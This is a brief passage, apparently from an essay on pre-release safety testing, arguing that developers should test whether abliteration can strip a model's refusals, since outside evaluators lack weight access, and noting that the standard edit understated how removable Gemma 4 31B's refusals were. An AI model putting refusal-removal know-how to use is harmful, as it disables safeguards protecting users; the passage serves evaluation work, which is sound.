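Outside evaluators can't abliterate a model that they can reach only through a hosted service, so before release the developer has to run the test itself or give them the weights. A company that can train such a model should be able to afford the test. The choice of method matters more than the cost, since a developer who had tried only the standard edit on Gemma 4 31B would have wrongly concluded that its refusals were hard to remove.
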